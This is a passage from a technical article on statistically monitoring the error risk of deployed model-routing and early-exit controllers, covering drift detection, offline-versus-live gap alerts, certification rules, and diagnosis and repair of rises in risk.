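One way to discard old results is to test only those within a recent window, such as a week. With 700 scored legal answers a week, the operator could raise an alarm when a week's error rate exceeds 16.7%. If the true risk were exactly 14%, the highest tolerated level, the alarm would go off in 2% of weeks, or about once a year. At a risk of 17.5%, it would go off in 71% of weeks. If the risk is still 11.5%, false alarms are extremely rare because 11.5% is well below the tolerated level.

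A short window can't detect small changes quickly. At a risk of 15%, the measured risk would exceed 16.7% in only about one week in ten, so detection would take about nine weeks on average. A longer window would be better at detecting small changes but slower to detect large ones. Checking a rolling seven-day window every day also makes a false alarm more likely than checking separate weeks.

The operator should compare the risk in each window with the risk at launch, not with the risk in the previous window. If risk rises by 0.1 points a week, no two successive weeks will look different, but after a year the risk will be 5.2 points higher.

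Another remedy is to restart the confidence sequence every month or after every release. Restarting at a release is particularly useful because a jump is likely then, and the new sequence contains no old data to dilute it. Each restart has its own chance of a false alarm, so twelve monthly sequences with a 2.5% chance each have up to a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a change detector that begins a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm, known as the average run length, is at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 2.5%, this average is at least 40 steps, which is 40 days if each step is a day, but less than half a day if each step is one label and 100 labels arrive daily.

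Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop efficient detectors with such guarantees that don't require a known distribution of losses. One type follows CUSUM, a classic method for detecting a change by accumulating evidence. In betting terms, its rule is

Mₜ = max(1, Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ(*zₜ* − *r*))

If the money has fallen below one unit, the test tops it up to one before the next bet, so losses don't accumulate over a long quiet period. If the operator sets the alarm level at 36,500 units, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 36,500 answers, or a year at 100 answers a day. With the same stake as before, the jump to 17.5% triggers an alarm after about 22 days.

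Each stake suits only one size of change. At a risk of 15%, each of these bets makes a tiny profit on average, but the stake is too large for such a small rise, so the money usually shrinks as the bets compound. The detector could then take years to raise an alarm. Shin and colleagues therefore combine detectors with different stakes.

The remedies compare as follows for a jump from 11.5% to 17.5% after 90 days, with 100 scored legal answers a day and a tolerated risk of 14%:

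| Monitor | Typical delay | False alarms if risk stays at exactly 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Running average since launch | Just over 100 days | At most a 2.5% chance, ever |
| New confidence sequence each month | 10 to 30 days | At most a 26% chance in a year |
| Separate weekly windows | 10 to 13 days | About one a year |
| CUSUM-style detector | About 22 days | At most one a year on average |

Weekly windows do well here because a week provides enough labels to detect a jump of this size. The CUSUM-style detector's guarantee is conservative, so it would raise fewer false alarms in practice than the table suggests. All the fast monitors will raise a false alarm if they run for long enough. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* notes that methods that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm often take longer to detect a change. For a legal slice,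 one unnecessary investigation a year is worth accepting to learn about a fault two or three months sooner.

An operator who never measured the risk at launch can still test whether it has changed. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes backward confidence sequences, which start from the present and work back through the data. If no constant risk is consistent with both the backward sequence and the ordinary forward one, the risk must have changed. The test also detects improvements, so the operator has to check whether the risk rose or fell.

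### Labels that arrive late

If reviewers take six days to return labels, every delay in the table grows by six days. The tests can still use the labels in batches when they arrive. Label-free signals are most useful during this wait, as are slices such as code, where a program can often score an answer within minutes.

Late labels are more dangerous when right and wrong answers take different amounts of time to score. Suppose users report wrong answers within a day, while reviewers take a week to confirm right ones. If the number of sampled legal answers then rises from 100 to 200 a day, each day's labels will include 23 wrong answers from the larger sample but only about 88 right answers from the old one. For almost a week, the apparent risk will be 21%, although the true risk is still 11.5%.

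Grouping labels by the date of the request prevents this false alarm. The operator adds each day to the test only after reviewers have scored nearly all of that day's sampled requests. Grouping by request date also assigns each error to the version that made it, even if the operator has since replaced that version.

### Labels that depend on the controller's choice

Timans and colleagues assume that the true label appears after each decision, regardless of what the system decided. This is realistic for their experiments on flagging outliers and predicting sets of labels. But a compute controller reveals only the outcome of the option it chose, and that choice may also affect how likely anyone is to score the outcome.

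The daily audit in the running example scores 300 of the cheap model's 1,000 legal answers and 200 of the expensive model's 9,000. It finds 75 and 20 errors, an unweighted rate of 19%. Weighting each error by its model's share of traffic divided by that model's share of the audit gives the correct rate, 11.5%. The weights are 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for the cheap model and 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for the expensive one.

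These weights must be recalculated whenever the controller's routing changes. If the controller starts sending half of the legal questions to the cheap model and the audit still scores 300 and 200 answers, the old weights still give 11.5%, while the current weights, 0.83 and 1.25, give the true 17.5%. A risk monitor with weights hard-coded at launch can't detect such a change.

Weighted losses can also exceed 1, while the bounds above require losses between 0 and 1. The operator can divide every loss by the largest possible weight, then multiply the resulting bound by that weight. The largest weight has to be fixed in advance, so the audit needs a minimum probability of scoring each option's answers. A lower minimum widens the bound and delays the alarm.

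When the controller stops choosing an option, the operator stops getting labels for it, and a monitor of that option keeps its last value. Missing labels also make it hard to monitor alternative thresholds. Timans and colleagues run a separate test for each candidate threshold and discard those whose risk has passed the limit. With a compute controller, the operator can't calculate a candidate threshold's loss on a request that the threshold would have sent to a different option from the one used. Shadow runs on randomly chosen requests can supply the missing outcomes.

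When a controller learns from its own results, each decision depends on earlier losses, so the scored cases are no longer independent. The betting test still controls false alarms. It compares the limit with the expected loss given everything that has happened so far, so it does not require the cases to be independent.

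## Detecting a gap between offline estimates and deployed risk

Before launching a controller, an operator usually runs it on a fixed evaluation set to predict its risk. If that prediction is wrong, a drift test may never reveal it. Suppose the evaluation set gives a legal risk of 11.5%, but the deployed risk is 17.5% from the first day. A drift test that uses the first week of live traffic as its baseline would find no change, so the operator also has to compare the deployed risk with the offline estimate.

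### Why the estimate can be wrong on the first day

An evaluation set can differ from live traffic in its mix of slices or in the difficulty of requests within each slice. The operator can correct for a different mix with simple arithmetic. A difference in difficulty is harder to correct for because the operator may not know about it. For example, a set of formal contract questions is a poor guide to plainly worded questions from tenants.

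The offline and live figures may also come from different scorers. If people score the evaluation set and the earlier model judge scores the live answers, a true risk of 6.2% in both sets will appear as 6.2% offline and 9.0% live. That false gap of 2.8 points is much larger than the real increases in the running example.

Production also includes things that a test environment often lacks, such as timeouts, fallbacks to another model and requests that leave the effort level unset.

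Offline estimates can also differ from deployed risk because users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives every model the same prompts, while in a live A/B test (which assigns users at random to two versions) people may write different prompts for each version. The two methods therefore measure different things and can rank the same models differently. For example, if a controller tends to give short answers, users may learn to split a lease question into three easier ones that no fixed evaluation set would contain.

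The offline risk estimate can be too low if the operator used the same evaluation set to choose the controller, even if that set matches the traffic perfectly.

### How choosing a controller flatters its score

Suppose an operator wants a risk of at most 12% on legal questions and has three candidate controllers. The one that uses the least compute has a true risk of 14%, the next has 13%, and the one that uses the most has 9%. The operator scores a separate sample of 400 legal answers from each and, among those with an observed risk of 12% or less, deploys the one that uses the least compute. The 14% candidate passes this test 14% of the time, and the 13% candidate passes 31% of the time. In about 40% of cases, the operator therefore deploys a controller whose true risk exceeds the limit, even though the 9% candidate would almost always have passed.

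Controllers that use less compute tend to have higher risk, so the acceptable controller that uses the least compute tends to be close to the risk limit, where a small sampling error can change whether it passes. Each additional candidate is another chance for an unsafe controller to pass.

Hu and colleagues, whose approval rules appeared in the discussion of false alarms, measured how often this happens. They used RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs from many models, divided into 19 task families. Their routers could decline requests, so each contract set a maximum risk on answered requests (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of requests to answer (40% or 60%). They built candidate routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20%, and tested the chosen router on the remaining 60%.

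Among the routers that passed the audit, the one that used the least compute broke its contract on the test data in 32.2% of deployments. Drift can't explain this, because the audit and test data were random parts of the same collection. The average breach was 3.15 percentage points and the median was 1.94. More than half of the failures broke only the requirement to answer a minimum share of requests. A router can reduce its error rate by declining more requests, so an operator who monitored only risk would miss these failures.

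Hu and colleagues also tried choosing the cheapest router on one sample and checking it on another. This deployed a router in only 63% of cases, and 21.1% of those deployments still broke the contract, so selection wasn't the only cause. A router whose true risk is slightly above the limit has a good chance of passing any single check, even on fresh data.

An evidence rule called MARC-P resamples the audit data many times to calculate an upper bound on each router's risk and a lower bound on the share of requests it answers. A router qualifies only if both bounds meet the contract by at least 5 points. The rule then picks the router with the largest combined margin among those that cost no more than 25% above the cheapest qualifying router. If no router qualifies, the operator deploys none.

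| Rule | Cases with a deployed router | Deployments that broke the contract | Relative cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes | 91.8% | 32.2% | 1.0 |
| 5-point margin | 87.7% | 7.3% | 1.4 |
| 10-point margin | 86.3% | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 15-point margin | 82.7% | 0.38% | 3.3 |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.73% | 2.4 |
| Pareto Testing | 84.4% | 0.60% | 3.0 |
| Learn-then-Test with Holm's correction | 78.4% | 0.12% | 3.2 |

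Each rule's cost is an average over the cases in which it deployed a router, taken from the runs whose objective was the lowest average cost. These averages exclude the cost of deploying nothing.

MARC-P achieved its low failure rate mainly by replacing the cheapest passing router with a different one. It did this in 77% of cases and deployed nothing in 14%. The replacements were more expensive, so its average cost per request was 2.4 times as high.

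A simple 10-point margin did almost as well, and where both rules deployed a router, their costs weren't clearly different. But the right margin depends on the size of the audit. In a separate experiment, a 5-point margin led to a broken contract in 10.7% of all cases when the audit used 10% of the data, and in 3.2% when it used 40%. The corresponding rates for MARC-P were 1.3% and 0.4%. MARC-P needed no adjustment because its bounds widen automatically when data are scarce.

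MARC-P was less reliable with routers that had learned to match questions to models. The cheapest passing router broke its contract in 34.0% of 983 deployments, compared with 3.7% of 828 for MARC-P's choice. When MARC-P's choice did break its contract, it missed by about 7 points on average, so an operator who uses the rule still has to monitor the result.

### What a risk certificate covers

The formal tests in the table come with a statistical guarantee. Learn-then-Test is the method that Dong and colleagues use to approve rules for stopping a model's reasoning early. It assumes that a rule is unsafe, meaning that its risk exceeds a limit α, and looks for strong evidence against that assumption. If the rule loses *k* of *n* calibration questions, the p-value is

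*p* = Pr[Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*]

This is the probability of *k* or fewer losses if the true risk were exactly α. The operator certifies the rule if *p* is at most δ, for example 5%. With 200 questions and α and δ both set to 5%, the operator can certify a rule with at most four losses, an observed risk of 2%.

Testing many rules this way would bring back the selection effect. To prevent that, the operator orders the rules from most cautious to most aggressive before looking at any calibration labels, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe rule can then be certified only if the first unsafe rule in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The operator can therefore deploy whichever certified rule uses the least compute, without further correction. Pareto Testing also stops at the first failure, but it uses separate data to decide the order.

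A certificate for a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 labelled questions without a loss, the same minimum as in the earlier pass-or-fail audit. A 1% limit would require 299. Testing two families of rules, such as static budgets and learned rules, raises the minimum for the 5% limit to 72 because each family gets only half of δ. With 25 or 50 questions, Dong and colleagues could not certify any early stopping, so their procedure fell back to full reasoning.

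The choice of test also affects how much compute is saved. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, the learned rule's average token saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

The guarantee depends on one condition, which is that the questions served later come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. To find out what happens when this fails, Dong and colleagues certified rules at 5% on one task and used them unchanged on another. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with rules calibrated on grade-school arithmetic:

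| Task served | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Lost-correct risk, static budget | Lost-correct risk, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 1,459 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Multiple-choice word problems | 2,564 | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| Multiple-choice academic questions | 3,062 | 13.0% | 15.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 4,309 | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Graduate-level questions | 6,809 | 26.3% | 27.4% |

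Across four models and 44 pairs of tasks, the static budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs. The worst result was 50.8%, for a static budget moved from arithmetic to competition mathematics. Seventeen of the static budget's 18 failures were moves from a task with shorter reasoning to one with longer reasoning. The learned rule uses each question's provisional answers, but this didn't make it more robust.

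The token savings would have looked excellent during these failures. The Qwen3-8B budget from the table cut 71% of the tokens on competition mathematics, compared with 34% on the arithmetic questions for which it was certified. A budget calibrated on competition mathematics would have cut 14%. An operator should therefore treat a sudden rise in savings, which can be measured without labels, as a possible sign that the traffic has changed.

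Moving a static budget from a task with longer reasoning to one with shorter reasoning usually kept the risk within the limit but wasted computation. The static budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while a budget calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

Dong and colleagues recalibrated both kinds of rule by repeating the certification on labelled questions from the new task. This brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 pairs, with a maximum of 3.6%. The recalibrated static budget saved as much as one calibrated on the new task from the start. For the learned rule, they kept the old classifier and recalibrated only its threshold. This controlled risk but did not always recover the savings. With the Qwen3 models, the recalibrated rule saved 23.1% of tokens, and retraining the classifier raised this to 28.2%.

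Dong and colleagues acknowledge that switching from one benchmark to another is more abrupt than most changes in production traffic. They didn't test a way to detect the change. An operator needs an alert when a certificate may no longer apply.

### How well offline scores predict online results

Operators also use offline scores to decide whether to release a change, often without testing it on users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) argues that this should depend on whether past changes that improved the offline score also improved the online result, not just on whether the evaluation agrees with human graders. An operator can learn this only from a record of similar changes that were measured both offline and online.

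Noise can make the relationship between offline and online effects look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true online effects, but sampling error in both measurements reduces the measured figure to 24%. A biased judge can do more damage by reversing the result. If a new version is truly 2 points better but the judge is 3 points less likely to mark its correct answers as correct, the measured effect is −0.25 points. Adding more test questions would reduce the sampling error in that figure but not the bias.

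Schultzberg then analysed 183 headline tests from Upworthy, a media site. A model judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The judge's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks, after correction for noise. This is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because clarity and clicks are different goals, but it shows that a precise offline score can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome it wasn't designed to measure.

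A more encouraging result comes from Meta, where Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, predicted how changes to a conversational assistant would affect user engagement over seven days. They trained a classifier to estimate from an assistant's response whether the user would return within six hours, then used earlier experiments to convert differences in the classifier's scores into predicted online effects. They fixed this conversion before running eight further experiments, which gave 113 comparisons between a new version and a control.

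The calibrated prediction reached 81.1% on F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects the method found. It never predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction. Without calibration against past experiments, the raw classifier score reached only 34.3% and made 31 such errors. Li and colleagues still recommend the method only for choosing which versions to test online, and agreement was weaker when the two versions had models of similar capability.

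*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's offline scores for proposed product strategies and the strategies' later results in A/B tests. This case is narrower because the scores were for plans rather than answers to users.

None of these online outcomes measured the share of correct answers. Users may return after a wrong legal answer that sounds helpful, so a controller could score well on engagement while its risk rises. The operator of a compute controller needs to compare offline risk with risk on live traffic, using the same definition of a wrong answer for both.

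### Building the gap alert

The alert starts with a separate offline risk for each slice, *r*, and each slice's share of today's traffic, *w*′. The operator reweights the offline estimate to today's mix and subtracts it from the audited deployed risk:

G = R(deployed) − Σ *w*′*r*

In the week described earlier, half of the legal questions went to the cheap model, but easier traffic hid most of the harm. Deployed risk was 6.4% and the original offline estimate was 6.2%, a raw gap of 0.2 points. Reweighting the offline estimate to today's traffic mix lowers it to 5.8% and widens the gap to 0.6 points.

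Both figures contain sampling error, so the interval has to allow for both:

SE(G) = √[SE(deployed)² + Σ *w*′² SE(*r*)²]

The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is G − 1.645 × SE(G). The operator raises an alarm when this lower end exceeds a tolerance ε.

Suppose the evaluation set contains 2,000 scored answers for each slice, and the live audit scores 1,600 answers a day, split between slices and options as in the earlier slice-by-option table. If the observed rates match the true ones, the alert gives these results:

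| Comparison | Offline | Deployed | Gap | Lower end after one day | Lower end after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, original mix | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Overall, today's mix | 5.8% | 6.4% | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Legal questions | 11.5% | 17.5% | 6.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

With a tolerance of 1 point, the alert on the legal slice goes off on the first day, while the overall gap still can't be distinguished from zero after a week. The operator should therefore run the alert on each important slice as well as on the total.

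Much of the overall uncertainty comes from the evaluation set, and longer monitoring can't reduce that part. Everyday requests make up three quarters of the traffic, so an error in their offline risk estimate has a large effect on the total. The lower end of the interval for the reweighted overall gap would rise above zero after about seven weeks of audits, or after six days if the evaluation set contained 10,000 everyday answers instead of 2,000.

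These intervals suit a single check, so an operator who checks every day should use a confidence sequence for the deployed risk. The alert also depends on the evaluation set covering every slice. If 2% of requests now concern a new subject with no offline data, they could add anything from 0 to 2 percentage points to the overall risk. Reporting these requests separately is better than assuming they resemble another slice.

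### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should reflect how much extra harm would justify an investigation. In the running example, each additional point of legal risk means 100 more wrong answers a day. If the operator has promised a legal risk of no more than 13% and the offline estimate is 11.5%, the tolerance can't exceed 1.5 points, because a larger gap would break the promise.

The operator then has to check whether there is enough data to detect a gap of that size. With 2,000 legal answers in the evaluation set, the offline estimate alone has a standard error of 0.7 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the alert would reliably detect only gaps well above 2 points, even with unlimited live audits. To detect smaller gaps reliably, the operator needs a larger evaluation set.

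Setting the tolerance before launch makes it harder to raise after an alarm, which is tempting, especially if the controller saves a lot of money. A record of gaps from earlier launches is also useful. If live risk has usually been about half a point above the offline estimate, the operator should add that amount to future estimates rather than widen the tolerance.

### A gap in the favourable direction

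Deployed risk can also be lower than the offline estimate, sometimes for a harmless reason. Operators often fill evaluation sets with difficult cases, so ordinary requests in the same slice may be easier.

A favourable gap can also come from faulty measurement. Suppose people scored the evaluation set and a model judge scores live answers. If the judge accepts 95% of correct legal answers but rejects only 40% of wrong ones, a true risk of 11.5% appears as 9.0%. The operator would see a 2.5-point improvement that hasn't happened. The gap may also appear because people with hard questions have stopped using the service.

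If deployed risk really is lower than the offline estimate, the controller may be too cautious. For example, when Dong and colleagues transferred static budgets from longer reasoning to shorter reasoning, the budgets kept risk low but gave up most of the possible savings. Before recalibrating, the operator should have people score a random sample of live answers to check that risk is lower. If it is, a new calibration may let the controller save more without exceeding the risk limit.

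### Complaints, retries and thumbs-down

User reactions can give a warning before reviewers return their scores. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of wrong legal answers and 0.2% of right ones. With 10,000 legal questions a day, a rise in risk from 11.5% to 17.5% increases the daily count from about 41 to 51. One day's increase could easily be chance, but the increase over three days would be almost three times the standard error. Reviewers in the running example take six days.

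The same increase can occur without more mistakes. If replies become curt and users start giving a thumbs-down to 0.32% of right answers, the daily count also reaches 51. An operator can estimate risk from complaints only if audits have measured how often users complain about right answers and about wrong ones.

These signals are more useful for deciding when to audit. For example, when the thumbs-down count for legal questions rises, the operator could score an extra 300 answers that day, chosen at random from the whole legal slice.

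Automatic checks have fewer problems of this kind because they don't depend on what users notice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends logging the operator's offline checks in production too, such as whether the output is valid JSON (a standard data format) and follows the citation rules. If 99% of outputs pass offline and 94% pass in production, the operator has a reason to investigate within hours. These checks don't show whether an answer is correct, so they can't replace the audit.

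### Running the evaluation through the live service

An operator can test the production system directly by regularly sending the evaluation set through it with the controller on. Anthropic committed to continuous evaluation of this kind after its tests missed the 2025 routing fault.

Using the same questions in both environments reduces the number needed to detect a gap. Suppose the operator runs 500 legal questions offline and again through the live service, and finds 30 that were wrong only in the live run and 10 that were wrong only offline. Risk is 4 percentage points higher in the live service, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. With two separate samples of 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

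Test requests should follow the same path as ordinary ones, including the default settings, timeouts and fallbacks. If the service caches answers to repeated questions, the operator has to bypass the cache, or the test will return answers from earlier runs. The runs should also cover busy hours, when timeouts and fallbacks are more likely. The operator should label the test requests in the log and exclude them from traffic counts.

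A good result shows that the live service handles the evaluation set as expected. The evaluation set may no longer resemble the traffic, though, so the operator also needs to audit real requests.

### Gradual rollout and soak periods

A gradual rollout limits the harm from a wrong offline estimate by giving a new controller to a small, random share of users first. The others stay on the old version, so the two can be compared under the same traffic. Versions should be assigned by user rather than by request, so that a conversation doesn't switch between them.

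Suppose a new version sends half of all legal questions to the cheap model. It causes 600 extra wrong answers a day if every user gets it, or 30 if only 5% do. The operator needs about 425 scored legal answers from each version to detect this change reliably, as calculated earlier. Collecting them at 100 a day from each version takes five days, and the last reviews arrive six days later. Over those 11 days, the 5% rollout causes about 330 extra wrong answers, compared with 6,600 from launching to everyone immediately.

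The soak period is the minimum time that the operator keeps the new version at one share of traffic before increasing that share, even if nothing looks wrong. It has to be long enough for the slowest important scores to arrive. Many teams would find an 11-day soak inconvenient, but a two-day soak would end before reviewers had returned any of the legal scores, so it would mostly detect crashes, delays and other faults that appear quickly. The operator could shorten the wait by paying for faster reviews of legal answers, or by assigning more users with legal questions to the test, though the second option would expose more of those users to a possible fault.

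A soak should normally last at least a full week, since weekday and weekend traffic may differ. The operator should also check that it includes rare conditions. For example, Anthropic's bug in clearing old reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that used only new sessions would have missed it.

If operators skip the online test for changes with very good offline scores, they see online effects only for the less certain changes. Schultzberg warns that this removes the evidence needed to check whether those scores still predict online results. The remedy is to run an A/B test on a random fraction of the changes that would have skipped it.

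## From alert to diagnosis and repair

Suppose an alert shows that legal risk in the running example has risen from 11.5% to 17.5%. The alert doesn't show the cause, and the right repair depends on it. Rolling back a model won't help if the traffic has changed, and moving the router's threshold won't help much if the expensive model has become worse at law.

### A diagnostic sequence

The operator can separate the causes with four checks, starting with the cheapest:

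1. Look in the decision log for version changes near the date of the rise. These include changes to the models, controller, prompts and defaults, and also to the slice labeller and the model judge, because a stricter judge raises measured risk even if the answers stay the same.
2. Replay a fixed set of legal questions. Run it through the old and new versions of each model, bypassing the controller, and compare error rates. Then run it through the old and new controllers and count the decisions that differ.
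3. Compare the cheap model's share of live legal questions before and after the rise.
4. Use the audit sample to compare each model's error rate on live legal questions before and after.

Each of the following causes would raise legal risk to 17.5%:

| Cause | Expensive model's error rate on the fixed set | Changed decisions on the fixed set | Live legal questions sent to the cheap model | Audited error rates (cheap, expensive) |
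|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes the expensive model worse | 16.7% | 0% | 10% | 25%, 16.7% |
| Someone moves the router's threshold | 10% | 40% | 50% | 25%, 10% |
| Tenants start asking in plain words | 10% | 0% | 50% | 25%, 10% |
| Legal questions become harder | 10% | 0% | 10% | 31%, 16% |

A moved threshold and a change in wording produce the same live figures, so the operator needs the fixed set to tell them apart. A shift towards harder questions shows up only in the audit. The table leaves out a fault in the cheap model because arithmetic rules it out. That model normally answers a tenth of legal questions, so its error rate would have to rise from 25% to 85% to add six points to the slice's error rate.

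Lee and Wong recommend audits because the chosen model's outcomes alone can't distinguish a bad routing decision from a change in a model. Lost-correct risk gives a quick indication of which occurred. It rises from 1.8% to 9% if half of the legal questions go to the cheap model, but falls slightly, to about 1.7%, if the expensive model gets worse, because there are fewer correct answers to lose.

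Now suppose the operator finds in the log that the provider updated the expensive model two days before the alert. The operator replays 300 legal questions, and the old version gets 30 wrong and the new one 31. The router also makes the same decisions as before, so the update did not cause the alert and rolling it back would not help. But the cheap model's share of live legal questions has risen to 50%, because the router is applying its old rule to a different kind of question. The operator reads a few dozen of the diverted requests and finds that they come from tenants.

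A replay of this size would have exposed a real fault. If the new version got 26 questions wrong that the old one got right, and got six right that the old one got wrong, the error rate would rise by 6.7 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Scoring 300 new answers by hand costs $900, while generating them costs only $6.60. Operators should also store the old version's answers and scores, because a provider may withdraw that version before anyone needs to replay it.

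When one release changes both the threshold and the expensive model, the operator should replay all four combinations of old and new. In this example, either change alone adds 6 points to legal risk, but together they add 9.3 rather than 12, because the new threshold sends fewer questions to the model that got worse. Undoing only one change would leave legal risk at 17.5%.

### Repairs, from fastest to slowest

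The costs and label counts below apply to the legal slice. A scored pair is one question answered by both models and reviewed by a person.

| Repair | Rough time | Added cost | Scored answers needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the slice to full computation | Minutes | $100 a day | None |
| Roll back the release | Minutes to hours | The new version's improvements | None |
| Recalibrate the threshold | About a week | $600 | 200 pairs |
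| Retrain the controller | Weeks | $5,000 | About 1,700 pairs |
| Replace an option | Weeks | $675 for each important slice, plus recalibration | About 225 for each important slice |

Whichever repair the operator chooses, they need about 220 scored answers to confirm that legal risk has returned to 11.5%. At 100 answers a day, collecting them takes just over two days, and the last reviews arrive six days later.

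**Full computation** moves 5,000 legal questions a day to the expensive model in the tenants' case and lowers legal risk to 10%. But the rule has to identify legal questions as they arrive. If it relies on the router's own classification, it will catch only the formally worded ones. The cheap model was answering just 500 of those a day, so moving them would prevent 75 wrong answers a day instead of 750. The operator needs a separate labeller, or a crude rule that matches words such as "landlord" and "deposit" and also catches some everyday requests.

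This repair can also fail if the expensive model lacks capacity. While half of the legal questions are diverted to the cheap model, the expensive model handles 26,000 requests a day. Adding the other 5,000 legal questions would raise its load by 19%, but sending it all traffic would nearly quadruple the load. Suppose it could then serve only 37,500 requests a day, and the rest timed out and fell back to the cheap model. If timeouts affected every slice equally, 62.5% of legal questions would go to the cheap model and legal risk would rise to 19.4%, higher than during the original fault. The operator should therefore switch one slice at a time, reserve capacity for it, and test the switch during a busy hour before an emergency.

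If the expensive model is the one that got worse, full computation does little. It would lower legal risk only from 17.5% to 16.7%.

**Rollback** is the natural repair when a release caused the rise, but it can't fix a change in traffic. The controller and models should usually be rolled back together, because the old threshold suited the old models. A rollback also removes everything else in the release, which might include a safety fix.

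Recalibration controlled average risk in all of Dong and colleagues' transfers between tasks. But a good threshold may fail certification on the first sample and need a second. With 200 scored pairs, a threshold with a true lost-correct risk of 1.8% would pass the earlier certification test for a 5% limit only about 70% of the time.

Recalibration works poorly if the router's scores no longer reflect difficulty. The router gives tenants' questions the same scores as everyday requests, so a threshold that sends those questions to the expensive model also sends many everyday requests there. That could cancel most of the $1,260 a day the controller saves on everyday traffic.

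**Retraining.** The tenants' case therefore calls for a router that can recognise plainly worded legal questions. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested how much data a router needs to start well. A random sample of 1,680 benchmark questions worked as well as the full training set. The same number of arithmetic questions worked less well, but still better than no data. This suggests that a representative sample matters more than a very large one, but the router used only 26 features, and a more complex router might need more data.

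Audited pairs are better data for retraining the router than the ordinary log, which reflects the old router's choices. The retrained router needs its own approval test and gradual rollout, so retraining is too slow to be the only response to an alert.

**Replacing an option** makes sense when a model has become worse and the provider won't restore it. A new model has no history, and estimating an error rate of about 10% with a standard error of 2 points takes about 225 scored answers in each slice. Taberner-Miller's router can adopt a model much faster. It sends the new model 20 requests unconditionally, then applies its usual rule. In simulation, it adopted a good, cheap model within about 142 requests in all 80 trials and rejected a bad one every time. That is enough to judge average quality, but 20 correct legal answers would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%.

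### Systems that respond automatically

Drift2Act (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026, *Drift-to-Action Controllers*) chooses among repairs automatically. It uses mostly unlabelled signals to estimate the type of drift: none, a change in inputs, a change in the correct answers for the same inputs, or a change confined to one subgroup. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on current risk.

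If that bound is within the limit, the system picks the low-cost action with the highest expected benefit minus cost: doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting the model to recent inputs or requesting more labels. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands cases to a fallback such as a human reviewer and schedules a rollback or retraining. Lamaakal and colleagues assign a cost of 0.2 units to a recalibration, 1.5 to a rollback and 12 to retraining. The system also has to wait a minimum time between major repairs.

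They tested it on tissue images from several hospitals, with a risk limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late:

| Method | Steps to detect drift | Steps to recover | Violations of the risk limit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 22 | 210 | 46 | 3.2 |
| Continuous adaptation | 18 | 74 | 3 | 58.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 35 | 96 | 9 | 41.5 |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 19 | 98 | 7 | 18.7 |
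| Drift2Act | 20 | 62 | 0 | 24.6 |

The alarm-only system detected drift almost as early as Drift2Act but took more than three times as long to recover, so most of the difference in recovery time came from how the systems responded. The absolute numbers should be read with caution. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until risk is back within the limit, but it reports 62 steps for a system with no violations, which should have a recovery time of zero. The violation figures also exclude cases the system handed off to people, so an operator has to budget for those people.

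The risk bound would be hard to use on the legal slice. With *n* labels and a permitted chance of error δ, it adds this margin to the observed risk:

√[ln(π²*n*²/6δ) / 2*n*]

If legal risk is 11.5% and the limit is 14%, the margin has to shrink to 2.5 points. With δ = 5%, that takes about 18,500 labels, or nearly two days of all legal traffic, while an ordinary interval checked once would need about 440. Until the system had enough labels, it would keep sending legal questions to people. A sharper bound would need fewer labels, but reviews would still take six days, so the risk estimate would always be based on answers at least six days old.

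Taberner-Miller's ParetoBandit router adapts the choice of model instead. For each model, it predicts quality from the prompt, adds a bonus if the prediction is uncertain, and subtracts a cost penalty that grows when spending exceeds the budget. It sends the request to the model with the highest total. The router also gives results less weight as they age, so a result from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

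To simulate a silent fault, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral Large's average quality score from 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests without changing its price. Under a moderate budget, the router cut the model's share of requests only from 71% to 50%, even though the model now scored below Llama-3.1-8B (0.79), which costs about one eighteenth as much. When Mistral Large's quality returned to normal, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests, and overall quality recovered to 97.5% of its original level.

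In further simulations, overall quality recovered to at least 97% of its original level within 608 requests if the fault had lowered the model's quality by up to about 17%, and within 1,216 requests if the drop was up to about 30%. For more severe faults, Taberner-Miller suggests waiting longer or having the operator demote the model by hand.

Early-exit thresholds can adapt in a similar way. The method of Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, tries ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1 and learns which earns the highest average reward. When the model exits at layer *i*, the reward is

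confidence × estimated reliability − λ*i*

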